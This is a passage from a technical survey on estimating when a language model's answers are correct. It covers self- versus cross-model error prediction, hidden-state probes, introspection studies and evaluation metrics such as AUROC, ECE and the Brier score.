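Let c be the true probability that an answer is correct, t the teacher's number and s the student's. The student's total error is

s − c = (s − t) + (t − c)

In the earlier example, a business should show an answer only if c exceeds 0.8. For an answer with c = 0.70, a teacher that is 0.08 too high outputs 0.78, and the business correctly withholds the answer. If the student then outputs 0.05 more than the teacher, its output is 0.83, so the business shows the answer and loses money on average, although neither error alone would have done harm.

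Over many questions, the errors can add up or cancel. Let a be the teacher's root-mean-square error, b the student's root-mean-square distance from the teacher, and ρ a number from −1 to 1 that is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction. The student's mean squared error is then a² + b² + 2ρab. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.10, its typical error is:

| Relation between the two errors | Student's typical error |
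|---|---|
| Same direction (ρ = 1) | 0.25 |
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 0.18 |
| Opposite directions (ρ = −1) | 0.05 |

A student trained on many questions often averages out the teacher's error when that error is sampling noise, but a systematic error remains. How closely a student matches its teacher is therefore weak evidence of the student's accuracy unless we know the teacher's error.

### Doubt, difficulty and knowledge of the answer

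An estimator can predict errors in at least three ways. It can detect the source model's uncertainty, for instance from token probabilities or hidden states. It can identify questions that models tend to get wrong, such as those about obscure people. Or it can check the source model's answer against what it learned in its own pretraining, since most estimators start from a network pretrained on a lot of text. All three raise the AUROC, but only the first measures anything about this particular source model's knowledge.

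The source model's firmness and the probability that its answer is correct diverge when the model is firmly wrong. The model that answers "Sydney" 98 times in 100 has a firmness of 0.98, but the probability that "Sydney" is correct is 0. The outputs below are invented.

| What the estimator relies on | Confidence in "Sydney" | Squared error as a probability of correctness | Squared error as a measure of firmness |
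|---|---|---|---|
| The source model's doubt | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The difficulty of the question | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Its own knowledge that the capital is Canberra | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.86 |

The estimator that has learned the capital correctly predicts that the answer is wrong, but it does not accurately measure the source model's belief. Someone who only wants to withhold wrong answers should prefer this estimator. But anyone who reads 0.05 as a sign that the source model is unsure would expect a different answer on the next try, and would almost certainly get "Sydney" again. Training on correctness labels favours the estimator in the last row, so a better test score can mean that the estimator has learned more facts, not that it measures the source model's belief more accurately.

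These other routes matter in practice, since LARS did fairly well without token probabilities and APRICOT did fairly well from the question alone.

### Two large models predict each other's errors

One way to find out how much the source model's own uncertainty contributes is to have an unrelated model predict the source model's errors. If that uncertainty matters, a model should predict its own errors better than an unrelated model does. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in *Generalized Correctness Models*.

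Both models wrote free-form responses to MMLU questions, and a judge model with access to the reference answers marked each response as correct or incorrect. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to predict its own correctness and the other's. In one version the estimator gets the question and the source model's response, and in the other it gets only the question. It predicts whether the response is, or will be, correct by answering "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is its confidence. They trained each estimator on about 10,000 examples. Accuracy in the table is the share of responses whose label the estimator predicted correctly.

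| Estimator | Source model | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with response | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.776 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 | 0.782 | 0.844 |

When the estimators were given the responses, Qwen predicted Llama's errors much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. They withheld the responses to try to remove that advantage, and the two estimators were then almost equally accurate on each source model. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

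The question-only accuracies are weak evidence for this. Predicting "yes" every time would score about 0.835 for Qwen and 0.783 for Llama, slightly more than any of the estimators achieved, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The AUROC values are more informative. Qwen predicted its own errors better than Llama did, by 0.031, which could be a sign of self-knowledge, but Qwen was also slightly better at predicting Llama's errors.

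Averaging over both models removes this difference in general ability. Self-prediction averages 0.755 and cross-prediction about 0.743 when the estimator sees only the question. The averages are 0.813 for self-prediction and 0.830 for cross-prediction when it sees the responses. So any advantage of self-prediction is small, and it reverses when the estimator can check the answer.

Fine-tuning might have hidden a signal that an unmodified model has, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models, without training, on themselves and one another. Self-prediction averaged 0.685 over the five models and cross-prediction 0.694. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every source model, but its AUROC was lowest on itself, at 0.794 compared with 0.819 to 0.844 on the others. This may be because a judge can't detect a misconception it shares with the source model, such as the belief that Sydney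 is the capital of Australia.

### One estimator for eight source models

If the source model has no special advantage, a single estimator can serve many source models. Xiao and colleagues built one, which they call a Generalized Correctness Model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the marked responses of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with eight other estimators, each fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B on the responses of only one source model.

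On MMLU, the general estimator had an average AUROC of 0.866 and an average accuracy of 0.829, compared with 0.825 and 0.807 for the specific ones. It scored higher on both measures for all eight source models. Calibration was nearly the same, with average ECEs of 0.024 and 0.026. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC was 0.901 for the general estimator and 0.869 for the specific ones.

The general estimator trained on eight times as many responses as each specific one, so the comparison isn't quite even. Xiao and colleagues checked whether longer training would close the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, longer training raised the specific estimator's AUROC from 0.857 to 0.894 and the general one's from 0.890 to 0.912. The general estimator stayed ahead, but by about half as much.

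To find out what the estimators rely on, they removed parts of the input. These AUROC values are for responses from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Input | Specific estimator | General estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone gives the general estimator more than half of its advantage over guessing. Adding the chosen option lets the estimator use its own knowledge of the subject, and the full response adds the source model's wording and explanation. The source model's identity matters much less. When Xiao and colleagues left the source model's name out of the version that receives only the question and chosen option, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847, though accuracy fell more, from 0.789 to 0.763. The estimator must therefore rely mostly on information that applies to all the source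 models, such as which questions are hard and which answers are right.

An estimator of this kind should become less useful as source models get stronger, because a larger share of their errors will be on questions the estimator can't answer either. Consistent with this, the general estimator's AUROC within the Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.894 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.878, 0.844 and 0.840 for the larger ones. But the stronger models' errors might just be harder to predict by any method, since the specific estimators' scores fell too.

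The general estimator transferred well to source models that were not in its training data. On Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for an estimator trained on that model's own responses. On Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.877 and 0.876, respectively. This suggests that the general estimator would still work after a moderate update to a source model, although its calibration could get worse if the update changed which questions the model gets right.

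New questions caused more problems. After training on MMLU, the general estimator ranked Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers as well as an estimator trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA estimator. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031. For a different task, translating questions into database queries, Xiao and colleagues trained a new version on six source models. It scored 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.929 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the specific estimators scored 0.838 and 0.901.

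A large enough model can use a source model's record of right and wrong answers without any training. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five similar questions with Gemma 3 27B's graded answers, Qwen's AUROC in predicting Gemma's correctness on MMLU rose from 0.725 to 0.796. Qwen3-8B didn't benefit from such examples.

### Borrowing another model's signals

Earlier work found that a different model's signals can replace the source model's. In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 didn't provide token probabilities, so *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) used the probabilities of another, often weaker, model as a surrogate for the source model's confidence. On nine of 12 question-answering datasets, this worked better than asking the source model to state its confidence.

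Combining the two signals worked best on all 12 datasets. For GPT-4, it raised the average score from 80.5% with stated confidence alone to 84.6%. These scores are areas under a curve, but they aren't comparable with the AUROC values above, because a random baseline scored only about 7% below stated confidence alone. The surrogate can't measure GPT-4's own uncertainty directly, so its success must come from what the two models have in common, such as difficulty with the same questions.

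Liu and colleagues take hidden states from a different, open model. In theory, they argue, this can work because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it. They add that a more powerful outside model might be worth using even when the source model's own hidden states are available. This reasoning is sound if the goal is to predict correctness, but the resulting confidence may reflect the outside model's knowledge more than the source model's.

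Liu and colleagues also cite Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), who study probes that predict where a larger model will be confident, rather than where it will be correct. Predicting this could help separate two reasons for a small model's uncertainty. If the larger model would be confident about the next token, the small model is probably missing a fact, but if the larger model would also be uncertain, the text may allow several continuations. However, the larger model can be confident and wrong, and a probe that predicted its confidence perfectly would reproduce that misplaced confidence.

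### What the source model's own hidden states add

Small classifiers on hidden states can predict errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used activations at the first output token to predict whether answers were correct, with about 75% accuracy. Another model's activations might have predicted correctness just as well, so this result alone doesn't show that the source model has private information.

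*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each probe predicts whether one of the models will answer a question correctly, using the hidden state at the question's last token from either that model or another. On complete test sets, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues.

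Ashuach and colleagues argue that such tests can hide private information. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a signal private to Gemma that predicts its success would usually predict Llama's too. The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

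On these questions, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions on all three factual datasets and for all three models. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B to the comparison, the advantage in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA and 0.015 to 0.025 on HotpotQA, but less consistent on Mintaka. There was no consistent advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving a stored fact.

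The effect is small in absolute terms. Ashuach and colleagues report it as about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Their figures imply that probes on a model's own hidden states had an AUROC of only about 0.49 to 0.57, averaged over layers, on the TriviaQA questions where the models disagreed. Choosing the best layer raises this to between 0.53 and 0.61.

The selection of questions may also exaggerate the advantage. The test set contains only questions on which exactly one of the two models succeeds, so any information in the outside model's hidden states about its own success is misleading about the target's. But selection can only have this effect if hidden states contain something specific to each model. The evidence from both groups is consistent with a small signal about stored facts that is private to each model and a much larger signal about difficulty that models share.

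That signal may be missing when a model firmly believes a wrong answer, which is when it would be most useful. Ashuach and colleagues cite a study by Chi and colleagues (2025), which found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves false information as when it retrieves true information. If so, no probe could use internal states alone to distinguish a firmly believed wrong answer, such as "Sydney", from a correct one.

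Probes at the end of the question also miss anything that emerges while the model is answering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. For answers that had not stated a result after 48 tokens, hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the margin is uncertain. Across questions, the hidden states didn't beat a fine-tuned language model given the visible text, but they retained some signal for comparing two answers to the same question.

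### Whether models can report on themselves

Related experiments test whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about its own states or behaviour that an outside observer can't get. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own replies, such as the second character it would write in response to a given prompt. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than the second's, and it still predicted itself well after further fine-tuning had changed its behaviour. This is evidence that a model can have an advantage in predicting what it will write, but the experiments didn't test whether it can predict if what it writes will be true.

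The choice of comparison model matters a great deal because, as Song and colleagues point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), two models trained on different data may differ in ways unrelated to self-access. They therefore asked whether a model's judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, predict its own string probabilities better than another model with nearly the same knowledge would. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the judgments did not.

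Song and colleagues used a similar standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). A model wrote a sentence at a high or low sampling temperature, then judged whether the temperature had been high or low. Other models made the same judgment from the same prompt and sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model's reports followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual temperature.

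The two sets of results can both be right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model predicts itself well without explicit awareness of its own processing, because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned abstractions. If so, a copy of the source model would be a reasonable starting point for a confidence estimator, but a closely related model might do nearly as well.

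### Facts a model stores but doesn't write

The case of the firm false answer has assumed that the source model believes what it writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give evidence that a model can favour a different answer internally. They define knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. For one question, it is the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one has the higher score:

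K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

They call knowledge hidden if a score based on the model's internal states gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's scores for six possible answers were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe on hidden states |
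|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1. Its low score for "BMW" correctly marks the answer as wrong and may also accurately reflect what the model has stored, even though the model writes "BMW" most of the time. The scores aren't good probabilities, since both right answers get less than 0.5, but K depends only on their order.

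Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. In all three models they tested, the probe had a higher average K than the best output-based score, by 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama 3 8B and 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The distribution of sampled answers would not reflect that knowledge, so a student trained to copy the distribution would not learn it.

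Both groups cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues that supports a similar conclusion. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Orgad's group found that information about truth is concentrated in specific tokens, and that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

A linear probe is too small to store facts such as who makes the B58, so the information must come from Gemma's hidden states. The estimator's own knowledge would be much harder to rule out if the estimator were a fine-tuned language model. But the probe was trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the output-based scores had no training, so some of the 40% may be due to the labels. The experiment also doesn't show that the knowledge is private to Gemma, because it doesn't compare Gemma's hidden states with another model's.

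Gekhman and colleagues warn that classifying single answers as right or wrong may require only a sense of uncertainty, since detecting a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. This warning applies to most of the estimators described so far. Ranking several answers to the same question is a stricter test of knowledge, and here the practical benefit was modest. Picking the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while perfect selection would have reached 44.3%.

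## How estimators are measured

The experiments so far mostly report AUROC and ECE, which often rank different estimators first. The right measure depends on how someone will use the confidence.

### Five measures on ten answers

Suppose a source model answers ten questions and gets six right. Each answer i has a confidence c(i) and a correctness label y(i), which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

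AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

This measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so it is suitable for choosing between estimators when someone will use labelled answers to set the cut-off later.

ECE sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

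ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − average confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. This is the measure to check before treating a confidence of 0.8 as an 80% chance.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c(i) − y(i))²

It penalises both poor ranking and inaccurate probabilities, so it suits people who will use the same confidences for several decisions where mistakes have different consequences.

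For a service that must answer a fixed share of its questions, the natural measure is its accuracy on that share. If it keeps the k answers with the highest confidence, this is

A(k/N) = (1/k) Σ y(i)

where the sum runs over the k answers it keeps.

If nobody has chosen the share yet, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) summarises all shares at once. Plotting accuracy against the share of answers kept gives a curve, and the PRR compares the area under it with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

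PRR = (area for the estimator − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A perfect order scores 1, a random order 0, and a worse-than-random order below 0. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) also use this score for long texts, whose quality is measured as a number between 0 and 1 instead of being labelled right or wrong.

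Here are three invented estimators for the ten answers:

| Estimator | Confidence in the six correct answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 for all | 0.6 for all |
| Overconfident | 0.9 for all | 0.8 for all |
| Mixed | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

And here are their scores, with the area for PRR averaged over keeping one to ten answers:

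| Estimator | AUROC | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | Accuracy when answering half | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 1 | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.83 | 0.295 | 0.157 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

The constant estimator has an ECE of 0 because its confidence equals the overall accuracy, but all 24 pairs are ties. The overconfident estimator ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but its confidence is 0.1 too low for the correct answers and 0.8 too high for the wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. Each of the three estimators is best on at least one measure.

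The Brier scores of the constant and overconfident estimators are close, but for opposite reasons. For groups of answers with equal confidence c and accuracy a, the score splits into two parts:

Brier = Σ (n/N)(c − a)² + Σ (n/N) a(1 − a)

The first part measures miscalibration, and the second measures how much right and wrong answers remain mixed. The constant estimator's 0.24 comes entirely from the second part and the overconfident estimator's 0.262 comes entirely from the first, so recalibration can fix only the overconfident estimator.

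This affects how useful the estimators are in practice. Suppose a business earns 1 for each right answer it shows and loses 1 for each wrong one, so it should show every answer with a confidence above 0.5. With either the constant or the overconfident estimator, it would show all ten answers and earn 6 − 4 = 2. With the mixed estimator, it would show six answers, five of them right, and earn 5 − 1 = 4. But if it first recalibrated the overconfident estimator, changing 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0, it would show only the six right answers and earn 6.

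ECE also depends on how confidences are binned. The mixed estimator's ECE is 0.295 with ten bins but 0.055 with two, if a confidence on the edge between two bins counts in the upper one. With ten bins, no bin contains more than two answers, so the accuracy in each is largely due to chance. Thousands of test answers reduce this problem, but ECEs from different papers may still not be comparable.

None of AUROC, ECE or PRR shows how many errors a user will encounter. Suppose an estimator accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the source model is right 90% of the time, 98% of the accepted answers are right, but if it is right 10% of the time, only 40% are, although the AUROC could be the same. A useful report therefore gives the source model's accuracy, a measure of ranking, a measure of calibration, and the accuracy of accepted answers at the share of questions the service intends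 to answer.

### Designing the test

A sound test needs three separate sets of questions: one to train the estimator, one to recalibrate its outputs and choose settings such as network size, and one used only for the final test. All answers to the same question belong in the same set, as in Agnimo and colleagues' split. Otherwise, the estimator could score well by remembering how hard that question was.

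Choosing settings on the test set makes the result look too good even if the settings make no difference. If ten equally good networks each had an independent measurement error of about 0.014 in AUROC, the best of them would on average look about 0.02 better than it is. Phillips and colleagues report the best of many network sizes, so their results have this problem.

The choice of baselines determines what a good score can show:

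| Baseline | What it means if the estimator does no better |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Training added nothing to the source model's own numbers |
| Estimator given only the question | The estimator may only have learned which questions are hard |
| Estimator given only the question and answer text | The token probabilities or hidden states added nothing |
| Answer length | The estimator may only prefer short or long answers |

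Baselines should have access to the same labels as the trained estimator. For calibration, the fair baseline is a log-probability score recalibrated on the same labelled questions. The LARS paper includes a text-only baseline, without which readers might have credited all of LARS's score to the token probabilities.

Every score should also be reported with a confidence interval. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 100 answers, 60 of them right, has a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.88. With 1,000 answers, the interval shrinks to between 0.77 and 0.83. Many reported differences between estimators are smaller than the width of that second interval.

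The interval should reflect the number of questions, because ten answers to one question aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. If all ten were always right or wrong together, counting them separately would make the interval about three times too narrow. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together, and recomputes the score, perhaps 1,000 times. To compare two estimators, one computes the difference between their scores on each resampled set of questions. If both estimators do poorly on the same questions, this gives a narrower interval for the difference than combining their separate intervals would.

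A test should report how many extra tokens the source model generates per answer, how much computation the estimator uses, and how much longer the user waits. A score from ten samples may beat a score from one pass, but the money for those samples could instead pay for a better source model. The comparison should also include the number of labels used in training, though the cost of labeling is spread over all later answers.

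### When the labels are wrong

All these measures treat the correctness labels as true, but automatic labelling makes mistakes. If the mistakes have nothing to do with confidence, they pull AUROC towards 0.5:

AUROC(observed) − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (AUROC(true) − 0.5)

Here α is the share of answers labelled right that are actually wrong, and β is the share labelled wrong that are actually right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right and the labelling method mislabels 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Then α is 20/590 and β is 30/410, so a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.81. The distance between AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion for every estimator, so their order doesn't change.

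Labelling mistakes distort AUROC more when they depend on answer length. Suppose a source model gives 50 one-word answers and 50 full sentences, with 30 right in each group. An estimator that gives short answers higher confidence based on length alone has a true AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If the labelling method marks every full sentence as wrong, the 30 answers labelled right are all short, and the 70 labelled wrong are 50 sentences and 20 short answers. The estimator's AUROC then rises to (50 + ½ × 20)/70 = 0.86.

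*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the confidence score and the labelling method share a bias, it always skews AUROC rankings non-randomly. Experiments with seven labelling methods, eight confidence scores, four datasets and four source models confirmed this effect for length bias. Labels from a language-model judge were the least biased by length.

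*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how large the distortion can be by comparing labels from ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that Ulmer and colleagues used for APRICOT, with labels from GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives AUROC on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a model's internal representations spread over.

| Score | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
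|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |

For Mistral, average log-probability looks slightly better than semantic entropy with ROUGE-L labels but far worse with the judge's labels. Its score falls from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower number. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge can also raise a score. For Llama on TriviaQA, average log-probability rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

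People also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" verdicts, compared with 74% of the judge's. The researchers deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers. ROUGE-L's main fault here is rejecting right answers, which can happen when the source model writes a full sentence and the reference is a single word.

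Showing the source model five examples of the expected answer format reduced the problem for Llama. The gap between the two AUROC values for effective rank, averaged over three datasets, shrank from 0.127 to 0.029. This fits the explanation that ROUGE-L scores partly reflected the format.

Judges make mistakes too, but on short factual answers they agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 answers with those of two people in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. GPT-4o agreed with one person on 93% of the answers and with the other on 90%, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%.

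Evaluations also need a consistent rule for scoring refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, while Agnimo and colleagues exclude refusals from their short-answer test. Counting refusals as errors could make a text-only estimator look better than it is, because refusals are easy to recognise from their wording.

### Changing the wording and changing the meaning

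Even with perfect labels, the usual measures can give a good score to an estimator that ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues show this with a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question's success rate is a random number between 0 and 1, and the estimator outputs that number for all ten answers. It has an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC is high because right answers come from easy questions more often than wrong answers do. But if the source model answers "Canberra" once and "Sydney" once to the same question, this estimator gives both the same confidence.

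Xia and colleagues therefore propose three further tests, none of which needs correctness labels:

- Prompt robustness. They reword the instruction in ten ways, for instance from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They keep the cases where the answer still means the same and measure how much the confidence varies. The score is 1 minus the average standard deviation.
- Answer stability. They sample ten answers to one prompt, group them by meaning and apply the same formula to the largest group.
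- Answer sensitivity. They take the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest and smallest groups, and compare it with the average difference within the largest group. The score is the gap between these two averages.

Suppose an estimator assigns confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 to two wordings of "Canberra" and 0.3 to "Sydney". The standard deviation for the two Canberra answers is 0.1, so the stability is 0.9. The average difference between a Canberra answer and the Sydney answer is 0.5. The average difference within the Canberra group is 0.1, because the formula also counts each answer's difference of zero from itself. The sensitivity is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

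An estimator that receives only the question always scores 0 on sensitivity because it assigns the same confidence to every answer to a given question, which makes both averages zero. More training or a larger network can't change this.

Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 source models, including GPT-4o, with 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. They left out methods that compare several samples, because the tests themselves depend on sampling. The table shows TriviaQA results averaged over the source models. P(True) is the probability the source model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. Platt scaling recalibrates a score by fitting two numbers to labelled answers.

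| Method | AUROC | ECE | Prompt robustness | Answer stability | Answer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Sequence likelihood with Platt scaling | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on the answer's last token | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| P(IK), a probe on the question's last token | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
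| Text classifier trained on correctness labels | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

P(IK) behaved like the estimator in the simulation. On PopQA, it had an AUROC of 0.82, an ECE of 0.08 and a sensitivity of 0.00. It still ranked best overall when Xia and colleagues combined all six measures, including the Brier score. That ranking is useful for deciding whether to ask the source model a question, but not for choosing between two of its answers.

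SAPLMA had the opposite problem. Its confidence changed with the meaning, but sometimes also when only the wording changed. In one case, it gave "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and "Concave" 1.00, although both were right. Xia and colleagues suggest this happens because the probe uses only the hidden state of the last token, which differs between the two answers.

A low sensitivity isn't always a fault. Platt scaling lowered the sensitivity of sequence likelihood from 0.20 to 0.05 without changing its AUROC, because it pushed the confidences closer together but kept their order, so a user with a suitable cut-off would lose nothing. An ideal estimator would also have a sensitivity of 0 on a question where the largest and smallest groups were "Sydney" and "Melbourne", since both answers are wrong and should get a confidence of 0. The simulation avoids this case by assuming that all wrong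 answers to a question have the same meaning.

A high sensitivity also doesn't show that the confidence moved in the right direction. An estimator that gave the right answer, "Canberra", 0.3 and the wrong answer, "Sydney", 0.9 would score well. Xia and colleagues partly address this by separating out the cases where one group was right and the other wrong. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.347 in those cases and 0.231 in the others, and SAPLMA had 0.270 and 0.170. Both methods are therefore more sensitive when correctness changes, though this comparison doesn't check the direction either. The sensitivity test is best for finding estimators whose confidence doesn't depend on the answer. AUROC among answers to the same question is a better test of whether they give the right answer higher confidence.

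### Forty-six estimators on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores predict hallucinations, meaning claims without support in a supplied text or in the knowledge a model should have from training. They compared 46 estimators on three open models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. They used four tasks, each with about 2,000 test questions. In RAGTruth, the response must stay faithful to a supplied text. PreciseWikiQA requires short facts, and LongWiki requires long factual texts. The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that don't exist, and the right response is to say so. People labelled the RAGTruth responses, and a Llama 3.1 70B judge labelled the rest.

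The table gives AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over the three models. Claim-conditioned probability takes the ten most likely tokens at each position and uses a natural language inference model to separate those that would keep the meaning from those that would contradict it. It then finds the share of probability on the tokens that keep the meaning and multiplies these shares across all positions.

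| Estimator | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (baseline) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average log-probability | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance (trained) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

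The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak. The best estimator on each task averaged only about 0.69 on RAGTruth, 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.65 on LongWiki and 0.73 on NonExistentRefusal. The definition of an error partly explains this. In RAGTruth, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't support it, but a source model may have low uncertainty about a true fact it learned elsewhere.

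An estimator's success on one task did little to predict its success on others. Agnimo and colleagues compared the estimators' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same source model on different tasks, the average τ was between 0.09 and 0.13. For different source models on the same task, it ranged from 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal to 0.71 on LongWiki. Someone choosing an estimator should therefore test it on their own task, even if a published comparison used the same source model.

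For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, response length had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty estimators. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. People labeled the responses, so word overlap can't explain the pattern. A longer response has more chances to include an unsupported passage, and one such passage is enough to mark the whole response as hallucinated. For example, if each sentence had an independent 10% risk of error, a three-sentence response would contain an error 27% of the time and an 18-sentence response 85% of the time.

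Only five of the 46 estimators were trained, and none of the five used correctness labels. Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation measure how unusual a response's hidden state is compared with those in the training set. The basic version averages the hidden states over the response to get a vector e, and computes

d = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

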